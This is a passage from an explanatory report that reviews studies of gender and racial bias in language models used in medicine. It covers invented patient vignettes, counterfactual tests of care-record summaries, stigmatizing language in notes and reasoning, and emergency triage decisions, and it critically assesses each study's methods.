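The researchers suspect that post-training causes the excess of women among the newer models' characters, partly because GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from before such training was common, made 82% of its characters men. That is weak evidence, since the newer models also differ in size and training text. The excess might also come from a narrower range of output rather than an attempt to correct stereotypes. If a model reuses a few names and most of them are women's, women will be over-represented even if no developer intended it.

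If the same shift affects invented patients, it would amplify the association for diseases more common in women and weaken or reverse it for diseases more common in men.

### More medical text doesn't fix the rankings

In *Cross-Care*, Chen and colleagues tested whether further training on medical text, or ordinary post-training, brings a model closer to real disease patterns. They used the same sentence templates as in their tests of Pythia and Mamba. They compared a version of Llama 2, Meta's downloadable model, with several models built from it, including Meditron, whose developers had trained it further on medical papers and guidelines.

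Neither post-training nor training on medical text brought the models' rankings closer to real prevalence. Kendall's tau between the models' rankings and the real ones was at most 0.33, with a median of −0.05, across all the models, sizes and languages in this part of the study. For race, versions trained on example answers or with a simpler form of preference training kept nearly the same order as the original model. Meditron and Meta's own chat version changed the order most, but did not bring it closer to the real one.

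In English, all versions of Llama 2 shifted towards women and away from Black patients. Such a general shift may only reflect a preference for certain words. Nobody outside Meta can tell whether the shift moved the model closer to its training text, because they don't have that text.

Clinical tests also give no reason to expect medical training to remove bias. In *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support*, Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024) tested eight models, now several generations old, on cases that differed only in the patient's race and gender. Among the medical models, Meditron was less likely to recommend pain medication for Hispanic women in three of five kinds of case, and Palmyra-Med was more likely to do so in one. The researchers compared many pairs of groups, so a few such differences could arise by chance, but they found no consistent advantage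 for the medical models.

### Bias that stays below the surface

A model can stop expressing a stereotype openly while still applying it when race is only implied. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), using tweets in African American English and standard American English. They asked models what the writer of each tweet was like, without mentioning race, and separately asked about Black people directly. They rated the models' top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

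Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. The average rating rose from 0.22 to 1.05 for direct questions and from −1.15 to −1.03 for dialect, but the change for dialect was not statistically significant. The researchers say that human feedback widened the gap between overt and covert stereotypes. The gap widened because the overt stereotypes became more positive; the covert ones did not clearly worsen. The two models may also have differed in other ways.

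A later paper, *Aligned but Blind* (2025), did find an increase in covert bias. In its word-association task, a model had to match "black" and "white" with negative and other words. An unbiased model would match "black" with negative words half the time. The pretrained model did so 64.1% of the time and the post-trained version 91.4%. But when the prompts included names that indicated race, the figure for post-trained models fell to 38.5%. The researchers suggest that post-training leads models to treat "black" and "white" as colors when the meaning is unclear. If so, part of the increase may have little to do with race.

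More recent models also respond differently to stated race and to dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two models refused more requests when users said they were Black, but almost none when users wrote in African American English.

These experiments weren't medical, but they affect how researchers should test medical models. A patient's message may contain dialect, and a hospital note may suggest race without stating it. A test that only changes "Black" to "White" could miss bias in both cases.

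### Which steps amplify, attenuate or reverse

Decoding is the most predictable step. With two possible words, a temperature below 1 amplifies the model's association, and a temperature above 1 weakens it. Preference training can also amplify the association if raters favor typical replies, and the two effects multiply. If preference training squares the odds and the user then sets a temperature of 0.5, an association of 60% in the text becomes 84% in the output.

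When raters or developers favor less stereotyped replies, preference training can weaken or reverse the association, as it appears to have done for many jobs in OLMo. The effect of example answers depends on their content. Further medical training can change a model's associations considerably, but there is no good evidence yet that it moves them in a consistent direction.

Outsiders usually see only the combined result of all these steps in a commercial chatbot. To separate their effects, a researcher needs copies of the model from before and after each stage, and should give every copy the same prompts at a temperature of 1.

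## Invented patients compared with real disease prevalence

A researcher repeatedly asks a chatbot to describe a patient with a given disease, counts the invented patients by sex and race, and compares the counts with published prevalence figures. The comparison can show that a model exaggerates sex or racial differences in who gets a disease, but not which stage of training or decoding caused the exaggeration.

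### A thousand patients per disease

Zack and colleagues established the design for these tests in a study of GPT-4. They tested 18 conditions, including sarcoidosis. Some, such as COVID-19, affect most groups about equally, and others, such as tuberculosis, have a real or perceived link to geography or poverty. For each condition, they ran ten prompts 100 times each, asking for anything from a one-line summary to a full case report.

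GPT-4 exaggerated the sex difference in diseases that mostly affect women. Where it stated a gender, 97% of its patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 96% of those with multiple sclerosis were women. The real American shares are about 74% and 76%, according to the figures Huang and colleagues use. For COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect the sexes about equally, GPT-4 invented clearly more men than women. It generally invented too few Hispanic and Asian patients, except for hepatitis B and tuberculosis, where it invented too many.

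Naming the United States in the prompt changed little. When the prompt named Canada or Norway, GPT-4 invented many more White patients for most diseases, but it still made too many of the sarcoidosis patients Black and too many of the hepatitis B patients Asian.

Decoding explains little of the gap between generated and real prevalence. Zack and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and found no substantial change between 0 and 1. If a single word decided each patient's race, a 97% share of Black sarcoidosis patients at 0.7 would correspond to about 91% at a temperature of 1, still far above the real share of about a third. GPT-4's probabilities must therefore have strongly favored Black patients before temperature was applied.

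### Two reasoning models

Docking and colleagues repeated the test on OpenAI's o3-mini and on DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025 that write out their reasoning before answering. They kept the 18 conditions, ten prompts and 100 runs, and asked for American patients, which gave 36,000 vignettes. The table shows how many percentage points each group's share of the output was above or below its real share. The figures are medians across the 18 conditions, with ranges in brackets.

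| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| White | −8 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +1) | −9 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian | −5 (−37 to 0) | −4 (−35 to +47) |
| Women | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

The median gap for Black patients had been 15 points with GPT-4. At least one racial group was off by more than 20 points in 12 conditions for GPT-4, 14 for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1. The newer models did no worse than GPT-4 on gender, where gaps that large appeared in 10 conditions for o3-mini and 12 each for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.

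The models worded their vignettes differently but kept producing the same kinds of patient. Fewer than 0.1% of the vignette pairs that the researchers compared were near-duplicates.

Docking and colleagues suggest that reasoning may amplify stereotypes, because the model brings up the link between a disease and a group before it chooses a patient. That is possible, but their comparison with GPT-4 is weak evidence for it. They took the GPT-4 figures from the earlier paper and did not run a non-reasoning model alongside the two reasoning models. Those two also differ from GPT-4 in their training text and post-training. Docking and colleagues argue that asking for American patients should have brought the newer models closer to American figures, so the real difference could be larger than the one they measured. But naming the country barely affected GPT-4, so it probably made little difference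 here. Running one model with its reasoning switched on and then off would be a better test.

### An exaggerated majority or a male default

Both models consistently invented too many patients of whichever sex the disease affects more, as expected if they amplify real differences in prevalence. A model biased towards men in general would also invent too many men with lupus, an immune disease that mostly affects women. A model with no information about the diseases would invent too many patients of the more affected sex for some diseases and too few for others. If the excess is male for diseases more common in men and female for diseases more common in women, the model has probably learned which sex each disease affects more and exaggerates the difference.

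In at least one condition, each model's share of women was 47 percentage points below the real one. If the models always exaggerated the majority, women must have made up between 47% and 50% of the real patients and no more than 3% of the invented ones. That fits the definition of amplification, but a model could produce the same result by making patients male by default.

In the largest study of invented health records, Huang and colleagues had seven downloadable models write 140,000 records for patients with 20 diseases. The models came from three families: Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama 2, and Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI. The table shows women's share of the patients for the largest model in each family and for the smallest model overall, which has 1.8 billion parameters. These shares exclude records with no stated sex, which Huang and colleagues included in their totals.

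| Disease | Real patients | Qwen-1.8B | Qwen-14B | Llama 2-13B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lupus | 89% | 91% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 74% | 81% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Major depression | 63% | 74% | 99% | 91% | 46% |
| Huntington disease | 50% | 31% | 24% | 8% | 20% |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 49% | 67% | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| Hypertension | 48% | 49% | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| HIV | 19% | 42% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

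Excluding incomplete records changes the comparison with real prevalence. Llama 2-13B did not state a sex in 21% of its HIV records. Men made up 79% of all its records, close to the real figure of 81%, but more than 99% of the records that stated a sex.

Huntington disease, an inherited brain disorder, is the most informative case in the table. It affects men and women equally, yet all seven models invented mostly male patients. Amplifying the real proportions can't explain this, because an even split has no difference to exaggerate. Either the models default to male patients or their training text describes mostly male patients with the disease.

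A male default with exceptions for well-known women's diseases would fit nearly the whole table. Exaggeration of the real majority would too, apart from Huntington disease. The two explanations would give different results for diseases in which women are between 50% and 63% of real patients, but the study included none. If a model generated mostly male patients for a disease whose real patients are 55% female, that would point to a male default.

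*Demographic biases in AI generated simulated patient cohorts* (2025) reports similar results. The study asked two older OpenAI models for 250 British patients each, without specifying sex, age or ethnicity. Judging by their names, 65% of one model's patients and 93% of the other's were men. The second model used only nine different full names, so its figure depends on a few name choices. Neither model invented anyone under 25 or over 56, although older people are especially likely to be ill.

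Researchers found the opposite in stories about workers, where recent models often wrote about too many women. Post-training may have changed how models describe workers more than how they describe patients, but the studies used different models and prompts, so the contrast is only weak evidence for this.

### The race of the patient

About half the population is female, so the sex at higher risk of a disease usually makes up most of its patients. A racial group at higher risk may still be a minority of patients, as in sarcoidosis. The next table shows Black patients' share of the records from the same three large models, this time including records with no stated race.

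| Disease | Real patients | Qwen-14B | Llama 2-13B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 42% | 89% | 68% | 96% |
| Sarcoidosis | 33% | 93% | 54% | 88% |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 25% | 8% | 2% | 19% |
| Multiple myeloma | 21% | 14% | 2% | 6% |
| Hypertension | 15% | 50% | 72% | 77% |

Black Americans make up about an eighth of the population. They are only slightly over-represented among real patients with hypertension, but their share of real bacterial pneumonia patients is twice their share of the population. The models greatly exaggerated the association with hypertension and understated the one with pneumonia. Qwen-14B and Llama 2-13B made Black patients under-represented among pneumonia cases.

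So the models did not just exaggerate every real difference. They may have learned from medical writers to mention race more often for some diseases than for others, though nobody has counted these mentions in the models' training text.

The results also vary widely between models. Yi-34B made 77% of its hypertension patients Black, while the smaller Yi-6B made 1% Black. Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more biased, but their trend for sex was not statistically significant, and they had only two or three sizes from each family. Black patients' share was just 1 percentage point too high when averaged over all seven models and 20 diseases, so the large excess in o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 is not a general feature of language models. By contrast, all seven models under-represented Hispanic patients, by 12 percentage points on average.

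These figures also help interpret the 44-point median for o3-mini. The two studies share 17 conditions, and in 14 of them Black patients' real share is above an eighth. An excess of Black patients in those 14 is amplification relative to prevalence. But in five of the 14, the real share is only about 1 to 3 percentage points above an eighth, so part of the excess may come from a tendency to make invented patients Black whatever the disease.

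None of this shows whether the models exaggerated patterns in their training text, which OpenAI and DeepSeek haven't published. The word counts from the Pile would be a poor substitute because they include every passage that mentions a disease, while an invented patient most closely resembles a case description that states the patient's race.

### A typical patient, a thousand times

The models may instead be writing prototypical cases, as Docking and colleagues suggest. Each request is for one patient, which the model generates without access to the other 999. Suppose 1,000 doctors each write one case of rheumatoid arthritis for a textbook. Since about three quarters of real patients are women, every doctor could sensibly choose a woman, and the textbook would then contain no men with the disease.

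DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning fits this explanation, because a phrase such as "more prevalent in women" leads to the same choice whether women are 55% or 95% of patients. That would explain why the larger models make about 99% of their invented patients female for both rheumatoid arthritis and lupus, although the real shares are 15 points apart. However, Docking and colleagues examined the reasoning of only one of their two models.

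The prototype explanation describes how a model turns an association into a patient, but not where it got the association or whether the association was fair. Nothing about pneumonia or Huntington disease makes a man the typical patient. Black patients are also not the most common group among Americans with hypertension, so a model that treats a Black patient as the prototype must be relying on what writers single out about the disease, which could itself be a stereotype.

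A researcher could test whether the skew comes from what a model learned by asking the same model what percentage of real patients are women. If the model answers 74% for rheumatoid arthritis but still invents only women, it has learned the proportion but doesn't apply it when inventing patients. If it answers 99%, the problem is in what it learned.

### Simulated patients who answer questions

Some medical schools go beyond written cases and have a model play the patient while a student asks questions. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Large Language Model–Powered Virtual Standardized Patients on History-Taking*, found that students who practiced this way improved their interviewing skills more than students taught by traditional methods. This gives schools a good reason to use simulators, which makes it more important to know what kinds of patients the simulators portray.

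*AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes* (Yesil, 2026) describes a preprint that audited the personal histories of simulated patients. The researchers used a scenario in which a student decides whether a patient should take drugs that prevent HIV infection. They varied six demographic characteristics in 216 combinations and simulated 4,320 conversations. Anal sex came up in the cases of 100% of gay men, 83% of bisexual men and 3% of heterosexual men. The six characteristics together explained 32% of the variation in the patients' overall sexual risk.

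Yesil writes that the model exaggerated clinical reality, but gives no real-world figures for comparison. Sexual behavior differs between gay and heterosexual men, so the model's figures alone don't show how much of the disparity is exaggeration. Whatever the true figure is, the 100% is a problem for teaching, because a student who never sees an exception can learn to guess a patient's behavior from their sexual orientation instead of asking.

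The audit also found that biases can cancel each other out. The model wrote scripts in which women drank more alcohol, but when it acted out the patients, it played the women as drinking less. An auditor who read only the finished conversations would have missed both biases.

### When over-representation does harm

If a thousand teachers each ask GPT-4 for one patient with sarcoidosis, about four in five will get a Black woman. Because teachers rarely see each other's requests, none will have reason to think something is wrong.

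If a student reads 20 of GPT-4's sarcoidosis cases, drawn at random, there is about a 50% chance that all 20 patients are Black. A student who used the cases to estimate risk would greatly overestimate the difference between Black Americans and other Americans. If 97% of real patients were Black, Black Americans would be about 200 times as likely as other Americans to have the disease, but the real ratio is between three and four. As Zack and colleagues warn, such a student might be too quick to suspect sarcoidosis in Black women and too slow to suspect it in everyone else.

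These studies counted invented patients but did not test students, so they can't show how much of this bias students absorb. Students also learn from lectures, textbooks and real patients, which might correct the bias or reinforce it. Variety would justify departing from real prevalence, but the models leave out the less common patients.

Missing patients matter even more when developers use invented records to train another model. Of the 1,000 HIV records that Qwen-14B wrote, one described a woman, compared with the 189 that would match the real American share. A developer could restore the proportions by giving that record more weight, but the data would still include only one woman's symptoms, age and medical history, so a model trained on it would learn almost nothing about how HIV affects women.

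## Summaries and notes compared with their source records

A model that invents a patient has to choose the patient's sex and race, but a model that summarizes a patient's record is given both, along with everything else it is supposed to report. A researcher can therefore run a counterfactual swap, which means giving the model two versions of the same record, one about a man and one about a woman, and comparing the summaries. Because the records differ only in the patient's gender, any consistent difference between the summaries must come from the model.

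The difference has to be consistent because summaries also contain errors that have nothing to do with gender. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) found that, of GPT-4's summaries of 100 hospital visits, 42% contained unsupported information and 47% left out something clinically relevant. If a model mentions a chest infection in the man's summary but not in the woman's, that could be chance, so a researcher needs to compare many pairs.

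The two versions of the record contain no association for the model to strengthen, just as a guideline that treats all groups alike contains none. A swap therefore measures a disparity rather than amplification.

### The same care record for a man and a woman

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, ran this test on records from a London local authority. Social workers there had written short descriptions of older people and their care needs between 2010 and 2020. Rickman removed descriptions longer than 500 words and those that would make no sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Rickman then used Meta's Llama 3 to correct the spelling and punctuation of the rest and rewrite each one for the other gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman kept a pair only if both versions had the same number of sentences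 and, apart from gendered words, the same number of words in each sentence. That left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men.

Four models summarized both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma, with 7 billion, were new in 2024. BART and T5, both from 2019, served as benchmarks. Rickman measured how positive the summaries sounded, how often they used words on four themes, and how often they used each word. The table shows the theme counts for the two newer models.

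| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language, such as "rude" | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma's summaries used significantly more words about health and appearance for men. They also described men's needs more strongly. "Unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex", as in "complex medical history", appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women. "Despite" was more common for women, often in statements that a woman was managing well despite her impairments. In one pair, the man's summary listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's mentioned only "health complications".

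Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in any theme or individual word, but the older models showed some differences. BART, for instance, used more subjective language for men.

To find out whether Gemma was adding unsupported illnesses to men's summaries or leaving illnesses out of women's, Rickman searched every record and summary for 54 medical terms. Across all four models, only 18 summaries contained terms with no basis in the record, 11 for women and seven for men. So the gap came mostly from details Gemma left out of women's summaries. Kornblith found far more unsupported content, but counted any unsupported information, not just diagnoses as Rickman did.

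The average gap was small. Each gender had 3,702 Gemma summaries, and the men's contained about one extra physical health term for every five or six summaries. Part of the gap may arise because Gemma tended to open women's summaries with phrases like "The text describes" and men's with the person. The word "text" appeared 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. Under a tight length limit, such an opening leaves less room for diagnoses. Comparing only the summaries with no length limit would show how much this matters. Whatever the cause, local authorities allocate care according to need, and a care manager who reads about "health complications" knows less about the woman's needs than about the man's.

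The tone of a summary is hard to interpret, because a positive summary can lead to someone getting less care if it understates their illness. Two automated tools rated Gemma's summaries of women as slightly more positive than its summaries of men, but the tools were unreliable measures of tone, since their ratings barely agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.09). Rickman rejected a third tool because it scored the original records significantly differently when only the gender changed. Using it would have made some of the tool's own bias look like the models' bias.

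### Must a model add a difference?

Llama 3 is evidence that models trained on biased text do not inevitably amplify bias, at least when summarizing. Llama 3 and Gemma were both trained on enormous collections of human writing and summarized the same records, but only Gemma introduced a clear gender gap. For physical health, Llama 3's counts for men and women were within 1% of each other, while Gemma's differed by almost 5%.

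However, Llama 3 had also prepared the records, and it may summarize text in its own style more evenly, although the check on sentence and word counts makes large differences between the two versions unlikely. Rickman found the same contrast between the models in about 400 artificial case notes, but language models had written those too. Repeating the comparison with records swapped by hand would show whether Llama 3's role in preparing them affected the result.

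The result also does not show that Llama 3 is unbiased in general. Rickman cites one study in which it also did better than Gemma on counterfactual tests, and another that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarized Wikipedia content. When its predecessor, Llama 2, invented HIV patients, almost all of them were men. Summarizing may be easier to do fairly because the record supplies the facts, whereas a model inventing a patient has to rely on the associations it has learned.

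*Whose Story Gets Told* (2026), a study of how models summarize people's accounts of their own lives, found racial and gender differences that larger models did not necessarily remove. It suggests that larger models may even add more bias when they interpret a story in their own words.

### Copied, removed and added wording

Summaries can also differ from their records in how they judge a patient. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, divide stigmatizing language in medical notes into doubt ("claims"), blame ("noncompliant") and maligning ("demanding"). A model can copy such wording from the record, remove it or add it, as in these invented examples:

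| | Record | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | "Claims her pain is 9 out of 10." | "Claims to have severe pain." |
| Removed | "Claims her pain is 9 out of 10." | "Has severe pain (9/10)." |
| Added | "Missed two visits because her bus was canceled." | "Noncompliant with follow-up." |

In the second example, the model removes the doubt but keeps the pain score. A summary that left out the pain would also contain no stigmatizing language, but it would be worse for the patient. In the third, the model presents a transport problem as the patient's fault. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that models may add assumptions about a patient's lifestyle or adherence to treatment once they know the patient's demographic group, even if their final answer stays the same.

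In one of Rickman's pairs, BART's summary of the woman said that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", while the man's summary left this out. Even if every word of that sentence came from the record, the model treated the two patients differently by including it only for her.

Whether any of this amplifies an association depends on how often it happens in each group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stigmatizing language appears in 100 of 1,000 records about Black patients and 50 of 1,000 about White patients, a gap of 5 percentage points. A model summarizes them all:

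| What the model does | Black patients' summaries with such language | White patients' summaries with such language | Gap | Compared with the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies all of it | 100 | 50 | 5 points | Reflection |
| Removes it from half the affected records in each group | 50 | 25 | 2.5 points | Attenuation |
| Removes it from 20% of affected records about Black patients and 60% about White patients | 80 | 20 | 6 points | Amplification |
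| Copies all of it and adds it to 10% of the other records in each group | 190 | 145 | 4.5 points | Attenuation |

A model can amplify the association between stigmatizing language and Black patients even if it only removes such language. It can also weaken the association while adding a great deal of stigmatizing language, which makes the summaries worse for everyone. A total count of stigmatizing words therefore doesn't show whether the association became stronger or weaker.

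### Stigmatizing language in written reasoning

Models may also use stigmatizing language while reasoning through a clinical task, before they answer. Yesil Science's *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning Over Real-World Clinical Data* (2026) summarizes an August 2026 preprint by Yang, Gu and colleagues, who tested 107 models on each of 35 tasks based on real clinical data. They used a language-processing tool validated by psychiatrists to search the models' reasoning for judgmental or stereotyping terms.

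Stigmatizing terms appeared in 84.06% of the combinations, but usually at a low rate. The rate was 2.35% for reasoning models and 1.70% for others, and it ranged from 0% to 33.33% across all combinations. The high and low figures are compatible. If the rate means the share of cases with a stigmatizing term, a model with a 2% rate has an 87% chance of using one at least once in 100 cases. The higher rate for reasoning models may not mean that they are more prejudiced, because they tend to write more and so have more opportunities to use a listed term.

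In 19.76% of the combinations, the model amplified the bias in the original notes. By the same measure, there was no amplification in the other four fifths, though Yesil Science concludes that AI multiplies human flaws. The summary doesn't explain how the researchers calculated amplification, or how much of the language the models copied rather than introduced. If a note uses "noncompliant" once and a model quotes it four times in its reasoning, the model uses the word more often than the note does without making any new judgment. A researcher would have to compare each term in the reasoning with the note to tell which ones the model added. Without separate rates for different groups of patients, readers also can't tell whether the models strengthened a link between stigmatizing language and race or sex.

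Models with higher stigma rates tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.304. The summary describes the lower accuracy as a direct result of bias, but a correlation can't establish the cause. Tasks about addiction, for example, might be harder and more likely to produce stigmatizing terms.

A model's reasoning is still worth examining. Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) studied how models reason about people with psychological conditions, and they argue that multiple-choice tests miss biases in the logic behind the answers. But stigmatizing language in a model's reasoning may never reach the patient's record if only the final answer is entered.

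### Notes drafted from conversations

Many clinics now use "ambient" AI tools, which turn the conversation between a clinician and a patient into a draft note that the clinician then edits and signs. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 66,297 sections of such drafts with the final versions at the University of California, Irvine. They searched both versions for 251 terms that earlier research had classed as stigmatizing.

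At least one listed term appeared in 21.4% of the draft sections and 24.0% of the final ones. Clinicians removed 4,014 terms and added 7,253. They removed at least one from 23% of the drafts that contained any, and introduced at least one into 8% of all sections. The final notes therefore had more of the listed language than the AI drafts, whereas one would expect them to have less if the tools were its main source.

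The word list makes the result less clear, though. "Control" accounts for about a third of all matches in the drafts, and in a medical note it often refers to blood pressure or diabetes. "Failure" is also on the list, although it appears in the common diagnosis "heart failure". "States" and "apparently" together account for about three quarters of the net increase after editing. "Apparently" can suggest doubt, but "patient states" is a routine way to report what a patient said.

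The list also misses changes in tone. "Refused" appeared 167 times in the final notes and at most 38 times in the drafts, which more often used the gentler "declined". Since both words are on the list, a clinician who changed "declined" to "refused" would make the note harsher without changing the total. Some of the less common additions, such as "poor historian" and "unreliable", are plainly judgments of the patient.

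Zhou and colleagues compared the clinicians' edits with the AI draft, so their figures show what clinicians changed, not what the AI added. Finding what the AI added would require comparing the draft with the conversation, which the study did not include. If a draft says that a patient "believes" a medicine is harmful, that word may have come from the patient or from the tool. The results also don't separate patients by race or sex, so they can't show whether the drafts or the edits widened any gap between groups.

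Recordings of the visits would let researchers trace each term to its source. Automatic transcripts would be less reliable because they contain errors. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of ambient tools that found an average of 13.9 transcript errors per note, about a fifth of which carried over into the note.

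## Clinical decisions when only the patient's description changes

A model that helps with clinical decisions may influence how soon a patient sees a doctor, which tests they get and whether they go home. Researchers test these decisions with counterfactual swaps, changing only the patient's stated race, sex or circumstances.

Many of these tests concern triage, the step at which an emergency department decides whom to treat first. Most American departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

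### One gap, several verdicts

A researcher can call the disparity in a swap test amplification only after a second measurement, of how strongly clinicians or the training text make the same distinction. Suppose a model sends 50 of 100 men to the emergency room but only 40 of 100 women with identical cases. The verdict on that 10-point gap depends on what clinicians do with the same cases:

| Clinicians' gap | Model's gap | Model compared with clinicians |
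|---|---|---|
| 15 points, more men | 10 points, more men | Attenuation |
| 10 points, more men | 10 points, more men | Reflection |
| 4 points, more men | 10 points, more men | Amplification |
| 5 points, more women | 10 points, more men | Reversal |
| None | 10 points, more men | A new disparity, with no association to amplify |

Researchers often report a flip rate, the share of cases in which changing the patient's description changes the decision. This can be hard to interpret because an erratic model can also have a high flip rate. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) had five models assign Emergency Severity Index (ESI) scores to 9,346 pairs of cases based on emergency records from a Boston hospital, with the patient male in one version and female in the other. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super changed its score in 43.8% of pairs and Google's Gemini-3-Flash in 11.7%, compared with about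 0.4% when the request was repeated.

But Nemotron's changes went against men and women almost equally often. By a rough calculation from the published ratios, it gave the less urgent score to the man in about 23% of pairs and to the woman in 21%. Gemini gave it to the man in 5% and to the woman in 6.7%. Each model's net bias was just under 2 percentage points, against men in Nemotron and against women in Gemini. Nemotron's instability would be a serious fault in a triage tool, but it is different from favoring one sex. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the clearest bias against women, giving them the less urgent score about twice as often as men. Two other models were close to even.

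A swap also has to change only one detail about the patient. Young and Matthews changed the patient's first name along with the gender. When they changed the gender alone, Gemini's bias disappeared and DeepSeek's fell from a ratio of 2.15 to 1.57. So in Gemini, at least, the word "female" alone did not lower a patient's priority.

Comparing models' reasoning is even harder than comparing their decisions. In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) changed the pronouns in 2,000 medical questions and in versions of them with one symptom or condition removed. They then scored how similar the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was across the pronoun versions. The average scores were about 0.85, where a score near 1 means almost the same content. In the less similar pairs, GPT-4.1 sometimes treated a different symptom as decisive or ordered the steps differently, even when its diagnosis stayed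 the same. However, the study has no score for two answers to an unchanged question, so ordinary variation between answers could explain much of the difference.

### More urgent care for Black patients

The best-known swap study is *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, published by Omar, Soffer and colleagues in Nature Medicine in 2025. The researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic. According to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, each case appeared with 32 different patient backgrounds, and the models produced over 1.7 million recommendations. That is about six per model for each version of a case. The recommendations covered triage priority, tests, treatment and mental health evaluation.

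According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often directed patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended advanced imaging, such as CT and MRI scans, more often for patients with high incomes. According to Mount Sinai, they more often recommended no further testing for patients with low incomes. These patterns appeared in all nine models.

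Omar, Soffer and colleagues compared the models' answers with a physician-derived baseline and with each model's own answer when the case didn't include the patient's description. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as the researchers judged clinically necessary. *AI health literacy* presents the same figure as a comparison with other groups, which would make it a measure of disparity rather than of unnecessary care.

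The physician baseline represents the care a case calls for, so it shows that the models departed from good care. That matters more to the patient than whether the models amplified doctors' biases. The baseline can't show amplification because it doesn't measure how doctors would treat the same patient after learning that the patient was Black or homeless.

Other models have since shown the same finding about race. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, mainly studied teams of models, but they first measured how five individual models responded to a change of race alone. They used 120 real emergency cases from the same Boston hospital. Each reading combined five independent answers from one model, and each model produced 1,440 readings. The table counts the readings where the two versions got different ESI scores. The last column subtracts the White count from the Black count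 and divides by 1,440. The subtraction cancels out chance changes if they are equally common in both directions.

| Model | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Net shift towards Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 127 | 26 | 7.0% |
| Llama | 99 | 11 | 6.1% |
| MedGemma | 93 | 24 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 | 80 | 25 | 3.8% |
| Phi-4 | 63 | 26 | 2.6% |

On balance, every model's scores shifted in the same direction, although they stayed the same in roughly nine readings out of ten. The 1,440 readings are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each case contributed 12 of them and a few unusual cases could have a large influence. The agreement between models from five developers is more convincing than any single row.

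The models tended to score patients as less urgent than the hospital's staff had, so in four of the five models the extra urgency brought the Black version of the patient slightly closer to the staff's score. One could as easily describe the bias in those models as too little urgency for White patients, so it isn't obvious which version got the worse care.

### Young women with a headache

The largest gaps come from *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026). Wong tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, choosing the cheaper, faster kind of model that a company would probably use in a symptom checker. The patient described two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and seeing spots. Only the patient's age and sex changed, and each model answered every version 30 times. The table shows how often each model sent the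 patient to the emergency room.

| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| No sex stated, 38 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Wong attributes the gap to the models' diagnoses. The symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull, which can come from a tumor, a clot in the brain's veins or idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), a condition with no known cause. IIH affects five to nine women for every man, mostly women of childbearing age. Gemini diagnosed IIH in all 60 women aged 25 or 38. Doctors usually manage IIH through outpatient appointments, so a model that diagnoses it may be less likely to recommend the emergency room. Among 65-year-olds,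 in whom IIH is much rarer, Gemini never diagnosed it and the gap disappeared.

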